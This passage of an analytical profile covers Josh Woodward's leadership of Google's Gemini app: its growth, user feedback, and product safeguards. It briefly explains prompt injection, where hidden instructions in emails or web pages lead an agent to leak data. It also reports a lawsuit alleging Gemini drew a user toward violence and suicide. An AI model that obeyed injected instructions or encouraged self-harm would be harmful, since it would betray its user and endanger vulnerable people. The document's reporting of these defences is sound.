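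Kantrowitz mostly credited Pichai's decision to make Google DeepMind the "engine room" that develops AI for all the company's products. One employee said hundreds of engineers had moved there from Search. Google also had its own chips and a decade of research to draw on, and Pichai got closely involved in reviewing products. Kantrowitz called NotebookLM a hit but didn't mention Woodward.

The timing suggests that the quality of Google's models doesn't fully explain the app's growth. In spring 2025 Google had a top-ranked model, but its app had a tenth of its rival's web traffic. In summer 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late while OpenAI and Anthropic released powerful new models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that some people inside the company partly blamed low morale for the delay.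 Yet the app passed a billion users that August. People may be slow to react to a better or worse model, but the app's growth clearly didn't just follow the rankings.

Google's reach probably explains a good deal of it, because the company can put Gemini in front of people who never went looking for a chatbot. It has made Gemini the replacement for Google Assistant in cars that use Android Auto and built it into the Chrome browser. In August 2026 it offered eligible students around the world a free year of a paid AI plan. Google's profits pay for all this, and for chips and researchers.

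AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google Search run by Liz Reid's Search team, passed a billion monthly users in a year, Pichai said in May 2026. The Gemini app took more than three years to reach a billion, counting from its start as Bard. (Google calls the app its fastest-growing product ever, so it presumably counts AI Mode as part of Search.) Google can evidently get an AI product to a billion people without Woodward. But it also owned Android and Chrome in Bard's early days, and Bard still fell far behind ChatGPT, so having access to all those users wasn't enough by itself.

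Woodward's influence is easier to see in the app's features. In his keynote at the May 2025 developer conference, he said he wanted Gemini to be the most personal, proactive and powerful AI assistant. In January 2026 the app gained Personal Intelligence, an opt-in feature that can draw on a user's Gmail, photos and searches. Critics have questioned it. That May the app added Daily Brief, a morning summary of what needs attention, and Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks such as organising files and preparing documents. These features closely match his plan. But according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026), all three began with paying subscribers in the United States or a small group of testers, so they can't have brought in many of the first 900 million users.

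Nano Banana is the best remaining case for giving him credit, but even that release depended on Google having a new image model and a great many chips. He seems to have run the app well during a period when Google had many advantages. Outsiders can't make a good estimate of how many of the billion users are due to him until Google publishes figures on how many people keep using the app.

### Complaints and fixes

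Woodward pays unusual attention to small faults for someone in his position. CNBC's profile describes his "Papercuts" work, fixing minor problems that annoy people every time they use the app. He also announces modest improvements himself. In late April 2026 he introduced "Branch in new chat", which copies a conversation up to a chosen point so the user can take it in another direction and keep the original (Jetstream, 2026).

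Some complaints were about bigger problems. After the May 2026 conference, one user wrote in *The 2026 Stability Crisis* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, that Gemini often got stuck on "Thinking…" and never answered, and that Google was switching people to a weaker model without telling them. The user asked for "fixes, not new features". This is one angry person's account, but reliability came up again when Woodward asked other users.

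On 8 July he used X to ask which of Gemini's remaining weaknesses surprised people and which ones Google "should have fixed a long time ago", as Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) reported. He got about 1,400 replies in twelve hours and more than 1,700 by the next morning. According to The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026), he said he had read them all. He then published the ten most common requests with an answer to each, which 9to5Google's *Google asks for Gemini app feedback & details top 10 requests* reproduced:

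| Request | Woodward's answer |
|---|---|
| Make connections to Gmail, Docs and Google's other office apps more reliable | Agreed; this "needs to be much better across the entire app" |
| Make "tool calling", the model's use of other software, more reliable | Agreed; expect "noticeable gains soon" |
| Add projects and folders for chats | Notebooks helped but were "not enough"; Google would rethink this |
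| Support custom skills and MCP, a standard way to connect AI models to outside services | Available early in Gemini Spark; wider access to come |
| Let Deep Research, which writes long reports, export to NotebookLM and switch models within a chat | Good ideas; Google would "figure something out" |
| Remove watermarks from Nano Banana images | Google would see what it could adjust under different countries' rules |
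| Allow editing of any earlier message | Google aimed to do it and keep branching |
| Improve the accuracy of voice dictation | A priority |
| Fix scrolling bugs in the phone app | "Doing this" |
| Loosen limits on images of celebrities | No change for now |

Woodward's answers are fairly candid. He admitted, for instance, that he "wasn't aware" of the Deep Research problems. But 1,700 replies is only about two for every million users, and people who follow a Google executive on X are hardly typical. Few ordinary users would ask for MCP. Dictation came only eighth on Woodward's list, but a month later Google said that 63% of users talk to Gemini aloud, which suggests that voice matters more to them than the list implies.

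Google has since delivered parts of the list. By the end of July it had made Gemini Spark available worldwide and connected Gemini to more outside services, including Dropbox and Zillow Rentals, according to Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in July's Gemini Drop* (2026). On 29 July it released dictation for Macs, which lets people hold down a key and speak into whatever window they are using. This is useful, but it isn't the same as making dictation inside the app more accurate.

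Whether Google has met the most popular request is the hardest to check. The complaint in July was that the app's existing connections didn't work reliably. On 26 August Google added Gmail, Spark and other services to Gemini Live, the app's spoken conversation mode, which let people manage their inbox by voice. Li (2026), in *Gemini Live gets productivity upgrade with Spark, Gmail, and other integrations*, called this a significant boost, but the new connections don't show whether Google has fixed the old ones.

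9to5Google expected tool calling to improve through better models. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July and, three weeks later, 3.7 Flash, which it promoted for coding and agents. Gemini 4 Argon followed in the app for paying subscribers on 13 October (Li, 2026, *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon*). Each model may well have helped, but Google hasn't published a before-and-after measure of the problem users described.

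Chat folders and the ability to edit earlier messages were still missing from Google's release notes on 29 July, three weeks after the request. Bug fixes like the scrolling one seldom appear in such notes, so the list of new features may slightly understate how responsive Google was. Woodward made no promises about celebrity images, although enough users had asked for looser limits to put the request in his top ten.

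## Public statements on AI risks, and the safeguards in the products

Woodward talks in public far more about how to build AI products than about their risks. He spoke most fully about the dangers at the end of the Sequoia Capital podcast in March 2025, when he ran Google Labs but not yet the Gemini app. When the hosts asked for one last contrarian opinion, he raised the subject himself by asking founders what values they were building into their companies.

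Woodward said founders could try to replace people or help them create, and that he was "on the side of wanting to amplify human creativity." He said Silicon Valley sometimes changes things for generations, and "they can change for good or bad". He urged people building with AI to "think about the consequences downstream".

He deserves some credit for bringing this up unasked. But he didn't name any consequence that worried him, and few people who make AI products would say they were on the other side.

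Earlier in the interview he was more specific, saying that people in AI talked too little about taste. He thought good design would be worth more as "AI slop" spread, and that people might come to value things made by humans the way they value craft goods, though he added that good work needn't come from a human. He also expected truth, and knowing "what is real", to matter much more than they already did.

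Woodward was most specific about agents. Labs had built Project Mariner partly to learn what would happen, "good and bad", if a model could control someone's browser. One hard question was when the agent should check with the user. Some people would want to know about every purchase, while others might be "okay for $5 but nothing more than that". At the time, Mariner had only "very blunt" rules, such as never buying anything, and he called finer controls an unsolved problem.

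He added little about AI risk in later interviews. In late 2025 he told Thomas that Gemini 3 would pause for the user's input at critical steps, and that the aim was to keep people "informed and in charge". He also expected AI to raise society's productivity and creativity 10- to 100-fold. The risk he mentioned in that interview was commercial. In early work, he said, "the biggest risk is that you're making something no one wants". The eight topics listed for Yang's October 2025 interview include product demos, speed and hiring, but not risk.

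People who have worked with Woodward told CNBC for its profile that he takes society's concerns about AI seriously. They have seen him make decisions, but they are also his colleagues, and outsiders can't check what he says in meetings. The products are easier to examine, but many people at Google worked on their safeguards, so the safeguards show what his teams released more clearly than what he personally argued for.

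### Nano Banana Pro

Google released Nano Banana Pro, a more capable version of its image tool, in November 2025. Its pictures could be hard to tell from photographs, so the Gemini app was making it harder to know what is real. Woodward had said eight months earlier that knowing this would matter more.

The first prominent criticism was about stereotypes. When people asked for pictures of aid work in Africa, the tool tended to draw white helpers surrounded by Black children. Google replied that some prompts can challenge its safeguards and that it would keep improving them. That reply would better suit a case where someone had tried to trick the tool. Here the request was ordinary, and the model added the stereotype by itself.

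Google has had this problem before. It had seen stereotypes in LaMDA, and its earlier image tool made the opposite error by varying the appearance of Vikings. A general instruction to vary people's appearance can fix the aid pictures but make pictures of Vikings inaccurate, so the model has to adapt to each request.

To help people recognise AI images, Google uses a visible mark and an invisible one called SynthID, which changes the pixels in a way that Google's software can detect. Users can ask the Gemini app to check a picture for SynthID. The visible mark helps someone scrolling past, but anyone can crop it out. SynthID is harder to remove, but it only helps people who are suspicious enough to check. It also identifies only images from Google's tools, so a picture without it could still come from another company's AI.

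Users have pushed against these limits, and in his July 2026 answers Woodward was more open to changing the watermarks than the restrictions on celebrity pictures.

### Personal Intelligence

One of the Sequoia Capital hosts asked Woodward whether people might one day let Google's AI use everything the company already knew about them. He said his team was trying this with its own data, and that it felt like having a "second brain". He said other people would need the right controls so they didn't feel they were "just giving it away".

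Ten months later, on 14 January 2026, he announced such a feature in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026). It lets the Gemini app draw on a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Woodward described standing in line at a tyre shop and asking Gemini for his licence plate number, which it found in one of his photos.

The connections are off by default. Users choose which apps to connect and can disconnect them at any time. They can also redo an answer without personal data, or start a temporary chat that doesn't use it. Gemini is meant to show where its information came from so that users can check it. It is also meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them if asked.

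Woodward wrote in the announcement that Gemini "doesn't train directly" on someone's inbox or photo library, but that Google does train on "limited info" such as users' prompts and the model's responses. The word "directly" matters because a response can contain something Gemini has just read in an email. To protect users, Google filters out or obscures personal data before training. In Woodward's example, Google wants the model to learn how to find a licence plate number when someone asks for it, without learning the number itself. This protection depends on how well the filter works, which users can't inspect.

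Woodward described it as an advantage that people's data is already at Google, so they don't have to send it anywhere else. Fortune (2026) pointed out that someone who broke into a Google account could get information gathered from several services. An intruder could already read the emails, but could also use the assistant, which can find a licence plate in seconds, to search them. Consent is also a problem, because an inbox is full of messages from people who never agreed to let an assistant use them.

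Woodward was unusually frank about mistakes for someone launching a product. He wrote that Google had tested the feature extensively but "we haven't eliminated" mistakes. Gemini might make connections between unrelated subjects, which he called "over-personalization", or miss that a user had divorced. It might also infer from hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course that they loved golf, when they were there only because their son loved it.

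His remedy was for users to correct the model or give the answer a thumbs down. That works for golf, where the mistake is obvious, but less well if Gemini leaves out a suggestion because of a wrong assumption, since the user never sees what is missing.

Woodward wrote that Google was starting with a limited group of subscribers in order to learn.

### Task mode

With Task mode, mistakes can now cost money. Google renamed it from Gemini Spark in October 2026. On 17 November, Woodward announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) that it was becoming free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Google expected this to give hundreds of millions of people an agent that could use their passwords and payment cards.

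The agent can also call businesses in the US. In Woodward's example, Gemini called two car dealerships at once, waited on hold, booked a service appointment and put it in his calendar in under five minutes. It told the dealership straight away that it was an AI, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), and businesses can opt out of such calls. Calling doesn't work in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska, as Rijo noted in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (2026).

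For purchases, the user can set a hard spending cap. The cap resembles the $5 limit that Woodward had described as unsolved twenty months earlier. Gemini then looks for the product and is supposed to stop and ask before it clicks "Buy". On supported cards, it pays with a digital token, a stand-in for the real card number, through a system that Google runs with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The receipt goes to Google Wallet.

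A spending cap limits the loss from a bad purchase but doesn't prevent one. With a $50 limit, Gemini can still buy the wrong $40 charger. The confirmation request is meant to catch such mistakes, but it works only if the user reads it.

The coverage doesn't make clear how strictly Gemini's confirmation step is enforced. Newsroom America reports that Gemini is "designed to pause" at critical steps, while Steele wrote in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (2026) that it requires human approval before it gives out payment or private account information. The model can't skip the step if ordinary software blocks the payment until someone presses a button, but it might occasionally do so if Google has only trained it to ask.

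Gemini carries out tasks in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer although it shares physical equipment with others. Google gives each account its own virtual machine and uses the hardware to isolate it from the others. If a malicious website takes control of the browser inside one, the attacker should be unable to reach other users' tasks.

But this isolation does less to protect users from their own agent. Gemini needs access to someone's emails or accounts to be useful, which exposes it to what security researchers call prompt injection. A web page or email can contain hidden instructions meant for the AI, such as an order to send private information to a stranger. A model that treats these instructions as its user's could leak an email without leaving its virtual machine or spending money, so a spending cap wouldn't help either. Google therefore filters for such instructions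 and uses Safe Browsing, its system for detecting dangerous websites. Its red teams also regularly attack the environment to find weaknesses.

For the earlier version, Google told people on its help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, not to type passwords or payment details into a task's chat, but to take over the browser and enter them on the web page themselves. It also told them to avoid tasks that used information they found sensitive, because Gemini "is still learning and can make mistakes". Many people would count paying bills and searching their email among such tasks, and both are now among the main uses Google offers for the agent.

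In November, Woodward again admitted that the agent makes mistakes, in almost the same words he had used for Personal Intelligence: "we haven't eliminated all of them". He again asked users to give a thumbs down when something went wrong. Neither announcement gave an error rate.

### Children and vulnerable users

In March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, sued Google in federal court in California over his death. They allege that two months of conversations with Gemini drew him into planning violence and then led to his suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). According to the lawsuit, he had come to believe that the chatbot was conscious and was his wife, Fortune (2026) reported. Gavalas died in October 2025, when Woodward was running the Gemini app.

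Google called the conversations part of a long fantasy role-play. A spokesperson quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* said that Google's models generally do well in such difficult conversations, "but unfortunately they're not perfect". Google also said that Gemini had repeatedly referred the user to a crisis hotline. Even if it did, that doesn't settle whether Gemini should have ended or changed the conversation when he no longer seemed to know what was real. The family wants damages and a court order requiring more safety features around suicide.

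In April Google updated Gemini's safeguards on suicide and self-harm. Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford, told KQED that companies can foresee some of these harms (*Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*).

Woodward doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the lawsuit or on protecting vulnerable users, including the Gemini app's younger users. The nearest thing found is an interview about which Video Highlight's automatic summary, *Head of Gemini*, mentions teaching children to be creative and to question technology's role in their lives. That concerns raising children rather than safeguards in the app.

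### Alignment, catastrophic risk and regulation

Woodward is also not known to have commented publicly on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) or on the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. He has said that agents should leave people in charge, which is part of alignment in practice, but he was describing how a product should work and didn't discuss whether more powerful systems would stay under control.

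Woodward came close to discussing AI risks once, in the Sequoia Capital interview. Asked what deserved more attention in AI, he named models that can write code and correct their own mistakes. If people thought progress was already fast, he said, "that totally changes the curve". Some AI safety researchers worry about this kind of acceleration, but Woodward talked about it as an opportunity and moved on.

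In a July 2026 answer about watermarks, Woodward acknowledged that countries have different regulations, but he didn't say whether he thought they were good.

His silence doesn't show that he is indifferent or holds any other view. His interviewers have mostly been investors, product specialists and a leadership coach, who asked about other things, and he may have discussed these questions privately or in a less well-known interview. Other people also speak for Google on the safety of its models. Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed the company's post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) when the model came out in October 2026.
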